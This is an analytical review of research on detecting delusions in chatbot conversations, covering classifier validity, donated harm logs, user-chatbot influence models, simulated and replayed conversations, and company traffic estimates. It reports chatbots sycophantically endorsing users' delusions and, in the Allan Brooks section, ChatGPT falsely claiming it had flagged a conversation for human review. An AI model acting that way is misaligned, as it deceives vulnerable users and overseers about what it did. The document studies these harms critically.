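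In *Cross-Platform Detection of Psychiatric Hospitalization via Social Media Data*, Nguyen, Lu and colleagues (2022) trained classifiers on Facebook, Twitter or Instagram data to distinguish patients in the six months before an admission from healthy people. The average F1 was 0.72 when training and test data came from the same platform and 0.43 when they came from different ones. Stand-in labels could not explain the drop, because the study used clinical diagnoses throughout. The most important features on one platform were largely unimportant on another, and a person's posts on one site tended to resemble other people's posts there more than their own posts elsewhere. The Twitter data included only seven patients, so the size of the drop is uncertain. Because the comparison group was healthy, a classifier could also score well by distinguishing people with the disorder from people without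 it, without detecting that an admission was near.

Pall and Yadav (2026), in *Cross-Platform Generalisation Failure in Mental Health Natural Language Processing*, also report a large fall in AUC, from above 0.98 to between 0.60 and 0.65 for the two models that had previously been trained only on general-purpose text. But in the test data they counted posts expressing anger as "stress" and posts expressing fear as "anxiety", so the fall reflects both a change of platform and a change in what the labels meant.

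A classifier trained on social media posts may not work on chatbot conversations, even if its labels are correct. People write posts for friends or strangers to read. In a chat, they ask questions, give instructions and respond to a chatbot that may have introduced many of the words they use.

A further weakness of forum labels is that the posts often name the condition. In *Anxiety Detection on Social Media*, Huynh and Pham (2026) used Reddit posts that counted as showing anxiety if they came from the anxiety forum, and 69.3 percent of these contained the word "anxiety" or a variant. When they deleted the names of conditions from all the posts and tested the models again, scores for detecting anxiety fell by 8.6 to 25.4 F1 points. A small language model trained on the forum data depended most on these words, and a large commercial model without such training depended on them least. Stronger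 general models may therefore reduce the problem, but some of the apparent skill still came from recognising the name of the condition.

The loss would probably matter more for delusions than for anxiety, because people with anxiety often know they have it and use the word, while someone who has stopped doubting a delusion is unlikely to call it one. DelusionScore, the measure used in *AI Psychosis*, also takes its labels from forum membership.

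Measuring symptoms with questionnaires avoids the problem of who joins which forum, but it does not guarantee a useful signal. Kelley, Ní Mhaonaigh and colleagues (2022), in *Machine learning of language use on Twitter reveals weak and non-specific predictions*, asked 1,006 Twitter users about their symptoms of depression and eight other mental health conditions. They trained a model to predict the severity of depression from the users' tweets. Its predictions were weak and not specific to depression. A flexibility monitor could fail in the same way by responding to distress in general.

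## Chat logs from people harmed by chatbot use

One advantage of developing a measure on chatbot conversations is that it avoids the need to transfer one from Facebook, which is a different kind of writing. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, a study led from Stanford University, uses the main collection of such conversations from people who became delusional. The collection holds 391,562 messages from 19 people who reported, or whose families reported, that chatbot use had harmed them psychologically. One of them died by suicide while messaging the chatbot.

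### How the researchers found the participants

Some participants answered an online survey, open from September 2025 to January 2026, that invited volunteers to share their chats and describe what had happened. Others came through the Human Line Project, a non-profit support group for people who feel that AI has harmed them emotionally. Journalists referred a few more whose stories they had investigated, and the reporting corroborated the events described in the chats. For most participants, the researchers had no diagnoses or later health records, and only four participants gave their age and gender.

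The researchers excluded eight logs in languages other than English, files that were hard to parse, and logs in which they saw no sign of delusions. The last exclusion makes sense in a study of delusional conversations, but it means every remaining log was selected for containing what the researchers set out to describe. The study also had no comparison group of heavy users who came to no harm. On average, the chatbots offered praise or encouragement in 65 percent of their messages to these participants, and they may well do the same for everyone. The logs can't provide a false positive rate for ordinary users either.

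One participant contributed 121,415 messages, 31 percent of the total, while the smallest log has 125. Eight logs came as PDF or Word files without message times. The other eleven cover between 346 and 1,006 days each, so some probably begin well before the harm did. Researchers could use these logs to compare a person with their earlier self, as a monitor for lost flexibility would have to do, but the published analyses don't include this comparison.

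About half of the logs involved pseudoscientific discoveries, and about half involved discussions of AI sentience. Only three participants felt that someone was watching them, so the man with the van would be unusual in this collection, and a program tuned on it might be worse at recognising beliefs like his. Most of the chats were with GPT-4o, so the chatbot's replies come largely from an older model.

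### How a language model labelled the messages

The researchers read samples of the logs, drew up 53 codes and reduced them to 28. Some codes apply to the chatbot's messages and others to the user's, such as expressing isolation, attributing sentience to the chatbot or showing delusional thinking. One user, for example, showed delusional thinking by reporting having met a woman twice since her death.

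There were too many messages to label by hand, so a version of Google's Gemini 3 labelled them. For each code, it read a message and the three before it, then scored how well the code fitted the message from 0 to 10. Most codes required a score of at least 7, but those about suicide and violence required at least 9. Averaged across participants, the model labelled 15.5 percent of user messages as delusional.

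To check the labels, the researchers took 20 messages for each code, ten that the model had flagged and ten picked at random. Three people labelled each of these 560 messages without seeing the model's answer. Kappa was 0.613 among the people and 0.566 between the model and the majority of the people. It is calculated as follows:

**kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)**

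The model agreed with the majority on 78 percent of the messages. The model answered yes to 53 percent of them and the majority answered yes to 34 percent, so they would have agreed about 49 percent of the time by chance. The actual agreement was 29 points above chance out of a possible 51, which gives a kappa of about 0.57. Researchers usually call this moderate agreement.

The model flagged 116 messages that the majority did not, and missed only 8 that the majority flagged. In the randomly picked half of the sample, which is closer to what a monitor would read, the majority agreed with 19 of the model's 49 flags (39 percent). These figures pool all 28 codes and come from logs chosen because they contained delusions.

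Agreement also varied widely between codes. Among the human raters, kappa was 0.93 for whether a user expressed isolation, 0.53 for showed delusional thinking, and 0.34 for implied that the chatbot was sentient. People tend to say outright that they have no one to talk to, but a reader often has to infer what they believe about the chatbot.

For users' delusional thinking, the model caught 8 of the 10 messages that the majority labelled delusional (a recall of 0.80), and 8 of its 12 flags were correct (a precision of 0.67). With only 20 messages, the 95 percent intervals are wide, about 49 to 94 percent for recall and 39 to 86 percent for precision. The recall is also probably too high, because half of the messages were chosen from those the model had flagged, so a message it missed could enter the sample only through the random half. If both figures were accurate, about 13 percent of user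 messages would be delusional rather than 15.5 percent, but the true share could easily differ substantially from both.

Two of the researchers also read every message that the model had flagged for suicidal or violent thoughts. They upheld 69 of the 81 suicidal-thought flags (85 percent), but only 82 of the 133 violent-thought flags (62 percent). In the 20-message checks, the model had been right on 8 of 10 flags for each code, so the difference didn't show. A company that validated a monitor on samples of that size could badly misjudge how often its flags are correct. The full review covered only flagged messages, so it doesn't show how many suicidal or violent messages the model missed.

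*Characterizing Delusional Spirals* states that its codes describe what happened to these participants and do not classify conversations as delusional or not. Several of the codes also fit harmless conversations. The researchers recommend using the tool only for broad statistics, or as a filter before people read the messages. They suggest that developers could use it to flag worrying patterns, but say that avoiding large numbers of false positives is an unsolved problem. According to Stanford HAI's *AI's Delusional Spirals and What to Do About Them*, they also acknowledge that privacy concerns could hinder such filters.

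Conversation length, a seemingly simpler signal, may reflect how the chatbot writes as much as how preoccupied the user is. In these logs, the rest of a conversation was on average more than twice as long after a message expressing romantic interest as after other messages at the same relative point. This held whether the message came from the user or the chatbot. The researchers did not establish whether the chatbot's writing or the user's preoccupation came first.

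*DelusionEval* replays conversations from the same logs to newer models. Researchers also used the logs to analyze how users and chatbots affect each other over the course of a conversation.

### A model of influence between user and chatbot

Mehta and colleagues reduced each conversation to a series of yes-or-no labels, one for each message, recording whether it endorsed a delusion. They then built a statistical model that predicts each label from the earlier ones. It works as follows:

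1. A message that endorses a delusion adds one unit, an "impulse", to a running total of influence.
2. The total shrinks by a fixed proportion with each turn of the speaker it influences.
3. The model multiplies the total by a weight and adds the result to that speaker's baseline log-odds (the logarithm of the odds) of endorsing a delusion.
4. When a new conversation begins, every total returns to zero.

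There are four totals because influence can run along four pathways: from chatbot to user, from user to chatbot, and from each to their own later messages. For a user's message, the prediction is:

**log-odds of endorsement = baseline + (weight × total from chatbot) + (weight × total from user)**

The table gives each pathway's half-life, the number of turns the influenced speaker takes before half of an impulse has faded. The last column is calculated from the published average weights and decay rates.

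| Pathway | Name in the study | Half-life (turns) | Effect of one endorsement on the odds that the influenced speaker's next message endorses a delusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot to user | Belief reinforcement | 0.81 | × 1.7 |
| User to chatbot | Belief mirroring | 0.46 | × 3.5 |
| User to user | Belief entrenchment | 2.40 | × 2.1 |
| Chatbot to chatbot | Self-consistency maintenance | 2.52 | × 2.6 |

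A user's endorsement strongly affects the chatbot's reply, but most of that effect fades within a turn or two. The chatbot's effect on the user is weaker at first and fades more slowly. For both the user and the chatbot, their own earlier messages have the longest-lasting effect.

Despite their short half-lives, these impulses can matter in a conversation of several hundred messages because they accumulate. When neither side has recently endorsed a delusion, a typical participant has a 4.8 percent chance of endorsing one in the next message. That chance rises to about 16 percent if the participant's last message and the chatbot's reply both endorsed one. If both sides keep endorsing delusions in every message, the chance eventually levels off at about 72 percent.

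Over whole conversations, the chatbot's accumulated influence on itself was the largest, averaging 1.09 on the log-odds scale. The average was 0.39 for the user's influence on themselves, 0.38 for the chatbot's influence on the user, and 0.24 for the user's influence on the chatbot. Mehta and colleagues compare the chatbot to a flywheel that keeps a delusion going after the user has started it. They conclude that developers should test whether a chatbot can recover after endorsing a delusion, which would not involve scoring users.

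The evidence that chatbots influence users comes from comparing the two-way model with a one-way version, in which chatbots can echo users' delusions but don't affect what users write next. The two-way model has only three more parameters, and its log-likelihood, which measures how probable a model makes the observed labels, was about 1,494 higher (p < 0.001).

That p-value is a poor guide to the size of the improvement, because the logs contain about 181,000 user messages and even a slight dependence would be statistically significant. On average, the two-way model gave the label that occurred a probability about 0.8 percent higher. The chatbot's endorsements help predict what the user will write next, but usually not by much.

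### Whether prediction shows influence

Economists call this kind of result Granger causality. One series of events Granger-causes another if it improves predictions of the second beyond what the second's own past provides. If chatbots influence users, chatbot messages should help predict what users write next, but this pattern can also arise without any influence.

Suppose a man is coming to believe he has found a formula for breaking codes. He asks the chatbot, "Would this work on a bank?" The question doesn't endorse anything. The chatbot replies that it would work on every bank in the world, and he writes back that he must warn the banks. The model attributes part of his last message to the chatbot's reply, though he may have been about to write it anyway. A manic episode could also produce this sequence if it made him ask leading questions first and announce discoveries afterwards.

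The labelling could also produce some of the apparent influence. When the language model labelled each message, it also saw the three messages before it, which it was told to use only to clarify the meaning. A user who replies "Yes, exactly" endorses a delusion if the chatbot has just stated one, but not if it has just suggested taking a break. It is reasonable to label the first reply as an endorsement, but this makes the user's label depend partly on the chatbot's message, even if the user would have typed the same words either way.

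Labelling errors cause a subtler problem. If the program misses a delusional statement by the user, and the chatbot then repeats the idea more plainly, the chatbot's message reflects what the user already believed. That alone will make it useful for predicting the user's next message. Mehta and colleagues acknowledge that they modelled the labels as free of error.

They would have preferred an experiment, but deliberately drawing people into long delusional conversations would be unethical. Even without an experiment, their result is a reason to doubt that chatbots merely echo users, and it fits the feedback loop proposed by Dohnány and colleagues. It doesn't show that any of the 19 participants would have stayed well with a different chatbot.

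An early-warning system could work without proof of cause if its predictions were good enough. But Mehta and colleagues fitted and compared their models on the same 19 people and did not test the predictions on anyone new.

### Endorsing a belief and being unable to doubt it

The model tracks how often a user endorses delusions over the course of a conversation, which is closer to entrenchment than to flexibility. Even the term "belief entrenchment" suggests more than the model measures, because here it means that a user who has just endorsed a delusion is more likely to endorse one again. "I still think the formula works, but what would prove me wrong?" and "Nothing could prove me wrong about the formula" would probably both count as endorsements, although only the first is flexible. Mehta and colleagues note that the labels capture the content of messages, not belief, conviction, distress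 or clinical state.

In any case, the model couldn't detect a loss of flexibility, because it gives each participant a single set of weights for the whole record. Someone who answered objections thoughtfully in January and dismissed them all in June would get one set of weights averaged over both months. The model also resets its totals to zero at the start of each conversation, so nothing carries over from earlier ones.

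The measure also does not distinguish a chatbot message that disputes a delusion from one about an unrelated topic. Both count as zero because neither endorses the delusion. Mehta and colleagues list the effect of refusals and corrections as a subject for further work.

Adding corrections would bring the model closer to measuring belief flexibility. A fifth pathway could run from the chatbot's corrections to the user's later messages, with a weight that could change from month to month. In a flexible user, a good correction should make endorsements of the belief less likely for a while. If a user's weight moved towards zero over several months, corrections would be having less effect, possibly because the user had become less flexible. But the corrections might also have become weaker, or the user might have come to distrust the chatbot. A user who was tired of arguing could also stop mentioning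 the belief, which the model would wrongly count as revision.

Mehta and colleagues currently consider their labelling method unfit for diagnosis, clinical triage, population screening or automated enforcement. They warn that it could stigmatise people or lead to unwarranted restrictions on their accounts. They think the statistical model could help protect privacy, since fitting it requires only the yes-or-no labels, not the text. However, a program would still have to read every message to produce those labels.

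### The transcripts of Allan Brooks

Allan Brooks, a father of three from Ontario, helped put the Stanford researchers in touch with participants. In May 2025, he became convinced during conversations with ChatGPT that he had discovered a powerful new mathematical formula and that the fate of the world depended on him. The episode lasted about three weeks. *An ex-OpenAI researcher's study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation* (Nolan, 2025) reports that the conversation took 300 hours and that Brooks had no history of mental illness. He is now suing OpenAI, according to *Man vs. Machine* (Milton, 2026).

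Steven Adler, who had worked at OpenAI for four years, obtained the transcripts with Brooks's permission. *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (Adler, 2025) describes how he ran OpenAI's safety classifiers on them. The company had developed and published these classifiers as part of research with MIT, and they score the chatbot's messages for sycophancy and similar behaviour. They flagged more than 85 percent of ChatGPT's messages to Brooks for "unwavering agreement" and more than 90 percent for affirming his uniqueness (Landymore, *Former OpenAI Employee Horrified by How ChatGPT Is Driving Users Into Psychosis*).

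The result shows that tools available at the time could detect ChatGPT's excessive validation in at least one serious case. Adler told Nolan that OpenAI had classifiers that could detect this, but that the signal was "disconnected from the rest of the safety loop". It is less clear whether OpenAI was running them on live conversations. Landymore writes that it apparently wasn't, or at least hadn't said that it was.

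A single known case can't show how accurate the classifiers are. Adler chose the transcripts because the conversation had gone badly wrong, and he knew the outcome before he ran the tools. A figure of 85 percent would be striking if the same classifiers normally flagged 10 percent of messages in long conversations that harmed nobody, but it would hardly distinguish Brooks from anyone else if they flagged 80 percent. The published accounts don't give the rate for harmless conversations. One case is also almost no evidence of how many others the classifiers would miss.

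These scores also describe only ChatGPT's behaviour. Brooks's own messages contain a good deal of doubt. Jutla, Onwuzulike and colleagues report that ChatGPT reassured him more than fifty times that the discovery was real, as he repeatedly asked for confirmation. One of his questions began, "You're not just hyping me up, right". A monitor that counted doubts the user volunteered might have rated Brooks as flexible in the middle of a delusional episode. His questions may have reflected real doubt or a wish to hear again that he was right. His reaction to good counterevidence would have been more informative, but ChatGPT answered these questions with reassurance.

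According to Nolan, who cites the *New York Times*, Brooks eventually gave up his conviction with help from another chatbot, Google's Gemini. This is roughly what one would expect if one-sided evidence had strengthened his conviction but left him largely able to revise it. If so, a perfectly accurate monitor for lost flexibility would have raised no alarm while he was being harmed. But he may also have lost some flexibility during those weeks and then recovered it. Raters could investigate this by marking each challenge to his belief in the transcripts and scoring his replies without knowing their dates, though no published analysis appears to have done so.

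The transcripts also contain false claims by ChatGPT about monitoring. Once Brooks realised ChatGPT had misled him, he told it to report the conversation to OpenAI. ChatGPT replied that it had done so, and later that the conversation was "marked for human review as a high-severity incident". OpenAI confirmed to Adler that ChatGPT could not trigger a review or check whether the conversation had been flagged automatically. Researchers who study donated logs therefore can't use a chatbot's statements to establish whether a company flagged a conversation.

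Brooks then wrote to OpenAI's support team, describing severe psychological effects and offering the full transcripts. The first personal reply explained how to change the name ChatGPT used for him, and later replies were also generic. OpenAI told Nolan that the conversations involved an earlier version of ChatGPT and that it had since improved its responses to people in distress. Brooks's plain account of the harm was a much clearer signal than any classifier score, but support staff still did not recognise how serious it was.

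## Simulated and replayed conversations

Researchers cannot rerun Allan Brooks's three weeks of conversation to see how he would have responded to a chatbot that disagreed with him, and it would be unethical to deliberately expose vulnerable people to a chatbot that reinforces their beliefs. Several teams have therefore replaced the user with a language model, so they can pair the same simulated user with different chatbots or repeat a conversation with a safeguard added. Another team kept real users' messages and replaced the chatbot.

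### Simulated users based on Reddit posts

*AI Psychosis* introduces DelusionScore, a number from 0 to 1 that measures how closely a message resembles delusion-related writing. To see how the score changes during a conversation, the researchers first selected two groups of people from an archive of Reddit posts from April 2019. One group was 1,166 people who had each posted at least 100 times in forums on subjects such as paranoia, hearing voices and depersonalisation (feeling unreal or detached from oneself). The comparison group had posted in forums on subjects such as engineering, physics, cooking and DIY, but not in the mental health forums. The researchers roughly matched the groups on how much people posted, the kinds of words they used and what they wrote about.

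They then simulated conversations in three steps:

1. GPT-5-nano receives five of a person's posts, with an instruction to reply in that person's style in one to three sentences.
2. It exchanges messages with GPT-5, Llama-8B or Qwen-8B for 34 turns.
3. A classifier gives each of the simulated user's messages a DelusionScore.

The classifier converts a message into 384 numbers that represent its meaning, then uses them to estimate the probability that the message is delusion-related. The researchers trained and tested it on 3,000 Reddit posts, half from each set of forums. Its balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) was 0.93 on the quarter of posts they kept for testing.

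| Chatbot | Psychosis-related forums: average score | Change per turn | Other forums: average score | Change per turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.75 | +0.021 | 0.37 | −0.013 |
| Llama-8B | 0.72 | +0.018 | 0.38 | −0.014 |
| Qwen-8B | 0.74 | +0.020 | 0.37 | −0.012 |

Scores rose for simulated users from the psychosis-related forums and fell slightly for the others. The same pattern appeared in conversations of 20 and 50 turns with Qwen-8B, the only chatbot for which the paper gives these figures.

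The rise is less certain than it appears in the table. When the researchers repeated the analysis without matching, the change per turn in the psychosis-related group was +0.014 with Llama-8B, +0.004 with Qwen-8B and −0.001 with GPT-5. They describe these results as noisier. But matching should mainly affect who is in the comparison group, and according to the published counts it removed nobody from the psychosis-related group, so it is unclear why that group's trend with GPT-5 should disappear without it.

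### What the score detects

The accuracy of 0.93 measures how well the classifier tells the two sets of forums apart. To check whether forum membership was a reasonable stand-in for delusional content, two annotators judged whether 100 of the posts were delusional. Their agreed judgments matched the forum labels for 80 percent of the posts (a kappa of 0.629). The classifier's higher accuracy suggests that it also uses clues unrelated to delusion, as happened with the stand-in labels on Twitter, although the two figures come from different samples.

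The most obvious clue is the topic. One of the paper's examples, from the depersonalisation forum, describes a feeling that the world is unreal and staged, and scores 0.94. Another explains how to improve heat transfer and scores 0.07. A program could separate these two by recognising physics. People with depersonalisation also usually know that the world is real, however strange it feels, so whoever wrote the first post may not have lost any flexibility. A harder test would be to distinguish the man with the van from a neighbour who is merely annoyed about the parking.

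The themes the researchers found in the conversations support the same conclusion. They include astrology, which the codebook for the donated logs does not count as delusional, and a "global issues" theme with keywords such as "warming" and "antarctica". With GPT-5, scores in the psychosis-related group rose by 0.006 to 0.013 per turn within each of the eleven themes, compared with 0.021 overall. This may be because conversations drifted towards higher-scoring themes, which would raise the score even if nobody expressed a belief more firmly.

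Scores for single messages are also erratic. In the paper's sample conversation about an imagined café, the user's first message, about another life that feels more real than this one, scores 0.42. A message from a comparison conversation, "He got himself a fat paycheck", scores 0.45. Later the café user's score drops from 0.88 to 0.48 from one message to the next, even though in the second the user describes the café as seeming to have a location already. The researchers paraphrased these messages for publication, which may explain some of the odd scores. When two of the researchers rated 100 conversation turns, their ratings matched the score's categories for 76 percent of them (a kappa of 0.519).

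A language model playing a user has no belief to lose, and even a perfect score would not change that. GPT-5-nano worked from five old posts and the conversation so far. When the chatbot calls the café's name "inevitable", more talk of destiny is a natural continuation of the text, whatever a real person would have thought. The researchers checked that each simulated user resembled the person it was based on. Its pattern of word use correlated at 0.75 to 0.80 with that person's posts, compared with 0.61 to 0.70 for a random person from the same matched group. This suggests a similar style, but it doesn't show that the simulated user would react to an argument as the person would.

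The imitation can also fail. In the sample comparison conversation, which begins with the paycheck, the simulated user soon takes the assistant's role and offers to design pricing packages for the chatbot. Its score falls to 0.04 along the way, probably because the conversation has turned to business advice. The researchers acknowledge that DelusionScore may partly reflect topic and doesn't measure how strongly anyone holds a belief. They call the simulations stress tests, which seems right.

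### Giving the chatbot the score

The researchers also tested the score as a safeguard. Before each reply, they told the chatbot the DelusionScore of the user's latest message and asked it to respond "accordingly", without explaining what the number meant or what to do about it. In the psychosis-related group, scores now fell by 0.017 to 0.019 per turn. The café conversation, which had reached 0.90 without the safeguard, ended at 0.21 with it. Two annotators judged whether delusion-related language was decreasing in each of 100 conversations, and their answers matched the presence or absence of the safeguard in 88 percent of cases.

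This result is promising for an intervention that requires no retraining. It is less clear that the classifier's scores caused it. The words "delusion score" in the instructions might be enough to make a chatbot cautious, whatever number follows them. The study compared the real score only with no score, so it didn't test whether a random number would work just as well.

The lower scores also don't show that the simulated users had become more flexible. In the café conversation with the safeguard, the score barely changes when the user starts to doubt the idea. It is 0.36 for a message in which the user insists that the café still means something, and 0.31 for the next, in which the user concedes that they had perhaps been thinking about it too much.

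*Lost in Delusion* suggests that checking for delusional beliefs may need to be combined with a recommendation on how to respond. The study asked four open-weight models to check for such beliefs before replying to a simulated user. In some conversations, the model also had to recommend how the chatbot should respond. The check and recommendation together made the models significantly less likely to confirm delusions. The check alone had a smaller effect, which could have been due to chance (p = 0.29). Asking the models to assess the user's distress instead did not make them less likely to confirm delusions.

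The checks were often wrong, with F1 scores ranging from 0.33 to 0.87. Llama-3.1-8B wrongly flagged delusions in 62 percent of the messages from simulated users who were distressed but not delusional, and OLMo-3-7B missed 80 percent of the delusional messages. Larger models would probably do better.

### Simulations checked by clinicians

*Lost in Delusion* has a better comparison group than DelusionScore. The researchers created 30 fictional characters from features of 40 reported cases and simulated each one twice, once with distress alone and once with the same distress and a delusion. Both versions have the same background and troubles, and both become more distressed over 16 turns until they express thoughts of harm. The topics still differ somewhat, since only the version with a delusion talks about a divine mission or a conscious chatbot.

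When asked to rate the user's distress, the chatbots recognised it almost as often in the delusional version as in the distress-only one, but some did much less about it when delusions were present. During the final, most dangerous phase, OLMo-3-7B suggested outside help in 66 percent of the distress-only conversations and 22 percent of the delusional ones. GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 did so reliably in both. In the weaker models, recognising a problem did not reliably lead to a safe response. A monitor could fail in the same way if no useful action followed its flags.

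To validate the simulated users, two of the study's authors with doctoral training in clinical psychology rated a sample of messages without seeing the rest of the conversation. Their ratings of distress agreed closely with the levels specified in the script (weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for near misses, was 0.81). Agreement on whether a message contained delusional content was moderate (0.57). Some of the disagreement may come from reading messages in isolation, since a remark that sounds harmless alone can be plainly delusional in context.

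These ratings show that the simulated users mostly followed the script, which sets how their conviction grows. In the sentient-AI scenario, the user is open to pushback at first and certain a few turns later, whatever the chatbot has said in between. The instructions also forbid the user ever to "correct, debunk, or push back" on the chatbot's claims about itself. The conversations therefore can't show what makes a person lose flexibility, but they could serve as a first test for a monitor, because the researchers know at which turn the instructions changed. A monitor that missed such a blunt, scripted change would be unlikely to detect a real one.

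*A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, 2026) describes SIM-VAIL, a test that covers a wider range of users. It combines five vulnerabilities, including psychosis, mania and depression, with six aims, such as having a belief confirmed or getting help with a risky plan, to make 30 simulated users. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played each user and tried to provoke unsafe replies from nine chatbots, in 810 conversations of up to 10 turns. The replies were most concerning for users with psychosis or mania, and they generally got worse as conversations went on. Simulated users with the same aims but no vulnerability received less concerning replies.

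The team recruited 27 doctors, who gave 488 ratings of single exchanges. Asked whether they could imagine a real person writing the user's message, they chose "reads as genuine" in 44 percent of ratings, "broadly plausible" in 36 percent and "clearly artificial" in only 1 percent. The doctors had no opportunity to judge whether a change of mind over several weeks was convincing, which is a higher standard than whether a single message is.

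The doctors agreed much less about how safe the chatbot's replies were. Two doctors' ratings of the same reply correlated at 0.41, and only 104 of the 375 exchanges had ratings from at least two doctors. Ten of the 27 doctors named a specialty, and none of them was a psychiatrist.

A language model also rated the replies, and its ratings correlated at 0.49 with an individual doctor's. Weilnhammer and colleagues conclude that the model is at least as reliable as an independent clinical judgment, but that standard is easy to meet when the doctors agree so little. If two doctors' ratings correlate at 0.41, a judge that captured their shared view perfectly would correlate at about 0.64 (the square root of 0.41) with each of them, well above the model's 0.49. Microsoft, which makes the Copilot chatbot, paid for the doctors' ratings, and one of the study's two corresponding authors works there.

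The table shows these results alongside one from *Lost in Delusion* on the chatbots' replies. Each statistic equals 1 when agreement is perfect, but the statistics are not directly comparable.

| Question | Whose answers were compared | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| How distressed is the simulated user? | Clinically trained raters and the script | Weighted kappa 0.81 |
| Does the message contain delusional content? | Clinically trained raters and the script | Kappa 0.57 |
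| Did the chatbot advise seeking help? | Five trained annotators | Alpha 0.88 |
| How safe is the chatbot's reply? | Doctors in SIM-VAIL | Intraclass correlation 0.31 |

The five annotators were not clinicians, yet they agreed with each other far more than the doctors did, probably because they had more training and a more specific question. Raters of belief flexibility would probably also agree more easily on whether a user offered another explanation than on how rigid the user seemed.

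SIM-VAIL also provides some evidence for monitoring the chatbot instead of the user. In each of several hundred simulated conversations, the researchers replaced the chatbot's first seriously concerning reply with a calmer one and let the simulation continue. The chatbot's next five replies were less concerning by about 0.4 points on a ten-point scale. The effect was small, but it came from changing a single message. Weilnhammer and colleagues suggest that classifiers could catch such replies before users see them, which would not require a company to judge anyone's state of mind. They designed SIM-VAIL to compare chatbots, not to predict the risk to an individual.

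The simulations above all used chatbots through programming interfaces. Kirgis and colleagues found that GPT-4o referred simulated users to outside help 40 times as often on the ChatGPT website as through the programming interface.

### Replaying real conversations

DelusionEval, the test by Moore and colleagues, replays 589 stretches of the donated logs, each up to 20 messages long, instead of simulating users. The researchers chose stretches in which the original chatbot had shown at least one of 16 behaviours, such as endorsing a delusion or discouraging self-harm. The model under test answers the user's messages one at a time, and a second model scores each answer. The researchers then replace the answer with the original chatbot's reply and add the user's next real message.

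Users therefore never respond to the new model. If the new model suggested that the van belonged to a plumber, the man's next message would still be his answer to the original chatbot. Neither replay nor simulation can show how a real user responds to contradiction, because replay can't capture the person's reaction to the new challenge, and the reaction in a simulation comes from a program that has no beliefs.

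DelusionEval can show how a chatbot treats a user's doubts and counterevidence. In stretches chosen because the original chatbot had dismissed counterevidence, 22.4 percent of its replies did so, compared with 13.2 percent of Gemini 2.5 Pro's and 0.2 percent of GPT-5.4's. These percentages are rough, because human raters of the donated logs could not agree on this behaviour. Still, if a user brought the same contrary article to two of these chatbots, one might well discuss it fairly while the other gave a reason to ignore it.

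Replay may understate the problem in real products. GPT-4o produced most of the original replies, and 86.2 percent of the originals showed the delusional behaviours that the researchers had selected for. When GPT-4o answered the same messages again, the figure was 50.3 percent. Some drop was inevitable because the researchers had picked the worst stretches of conversation, but the replay also lacked features of the real product, such as memory of earlier conversations. Moore and colleagues caution that a good result does not show that a model is clinically safe.

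The most useful finding for monitoring is that GPT-5.4 behaved worse when given more of the earlier conversation. The researchers gave it up to 400 earlier messages from the same conversation before each stretch. With 350 extra messages, it failed to discourage self-harm in 41.1 percent of its replies to users with suicidal thoughts, compared with 30.0 percent without the extra messages. Each additional 100 messages also raised the rate of delusional behaviours, such as claiming to be sentient, by about 4 percentage points. That estimate controls for how often the chatbot had behaved this way earlier in the conversation, so copying its own earlier replies does not fully explain the increase.

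A company that tests its chatbot only on short conversations would therefore miss some of the harm. Conversation length also makes it harder to compare users with their earlier selves. If the man with the van kept everything in one long conversation, the chatbot might object less firmly by the fourth week, and his flexibility score could fall even if he had not changed. A fair comparison would need challenges of similar strength at similar points in a conversation.

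## Company measurements of live traffic and the base rate problem

Simulations and replays can't show how common delusions are among real users, or how many healthy people a monitor would flag. Chatbot companies are in the best position to find out, because they hold the conversations. OpenAI and Anthropic have both published estimates from live traffic. These give a rough idea of how small a share of users a monitor would be trying to detect, although neither company measured belief flexibility.

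### OpenAI's weekly estimate

In early 2025, OpenAI did not see how many disturbing conversations its users were having. According to Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, OpenAI's investigators were looking for problems such as fraud and foreign influence operations.

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimates that around 0.07 percent of users show possible signs of a mental health emergency related to psychosis or mania in a given week, and that 0.01 percent of messages contain such signs. For comparison, about 0.15 percent of users had conversations that explicitly indicated possible suicidal planning or intent. As of December 2026, OpenAI does not appear to have published a newer estimate.

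Together, the two percentages for psychosis and mania suggest that each case may be based on little text. If all the flagged messages came from the flagged users, each of these users sent, on average, one flagged message for every seven messages the average user sends in total. If the average user sends 21 messages a week, that is three flagged messages per flagged user. Three messages may be enough to recognise an emergency, but they would rarely be enough to tell whether someone can still doubt a belief.

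The category also differs from lost flexibility. Mania can occur without a fixed false belief, and people with delusions can still be flexible. In his fourth week, the man with the van is certain and dismisses every objection, but if he is calm and still goes to work, his chats might not count as an emergency.

OpenAI warns that the estimates may change substantially as its methods improve. It also says that a detector with useful recall will produce some false positives. The company compares the problem to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. It does not publish its detector's sensitivity or specificity, so outsiders can't work out how much of the 0.07 percent is false positives.

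The same announcement reports that psychiatrists and psychologists who reviewed more than 1,800 of the models' responses in serious mental health situations agreed with one another 71 to 77 percent of the time. They were judging whether the chatbot's response was desirable, not whether the user was ill, so these figures are not evidence about the detector. Some of this agreement would occur by chance. If each clinician approved of half the responses, it would correspond to a kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, of 0.42 to 0.54. If each approved of 80 percent, kappa would be only 0.09 to 0.28.

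OpenAI's main test in this area also grades the chatbot's replies. The *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a set of difficult conversations in which users show signs of isolated delusions, psychosis or mania. The share of acceptable replies rose from 27 percent with the August version of the model to 93 percent with the October version. OpenAI chose cases that its existing models handled badly, so these percentages don't describe ordinary traffic.

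OpenAI estimates that the update reduced unsatisfactory replies in challenging mental health conversations by 65 percent in live traffic. The company had to detect these conversations before it could measure the replies, so if its detector missed users who describe a delusion calmly, the estimate would exclude the chatbot's replies to them.

### Safety summaries

A monitor for lost flexibility would have to compare what a user writes in different weeks, often in separate conversations. OpenAI carries some information between conversations, but for other purposes. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (OpenAI, May 2026) describes "safety summaries", short factual notes about earlier conversations that may matter in rare, high-risk situations. A specially trained model writes the notes. ChatGPT keeps them for a limited time and uses them only when they are relevant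 to a serious safety concern.

The summaries cover suicide, self-harm and harm to others, but not delusions. OpenAI mentions biology and cyber safety as possible extensions, and it does not appear to have extended the summaries to delusions since.

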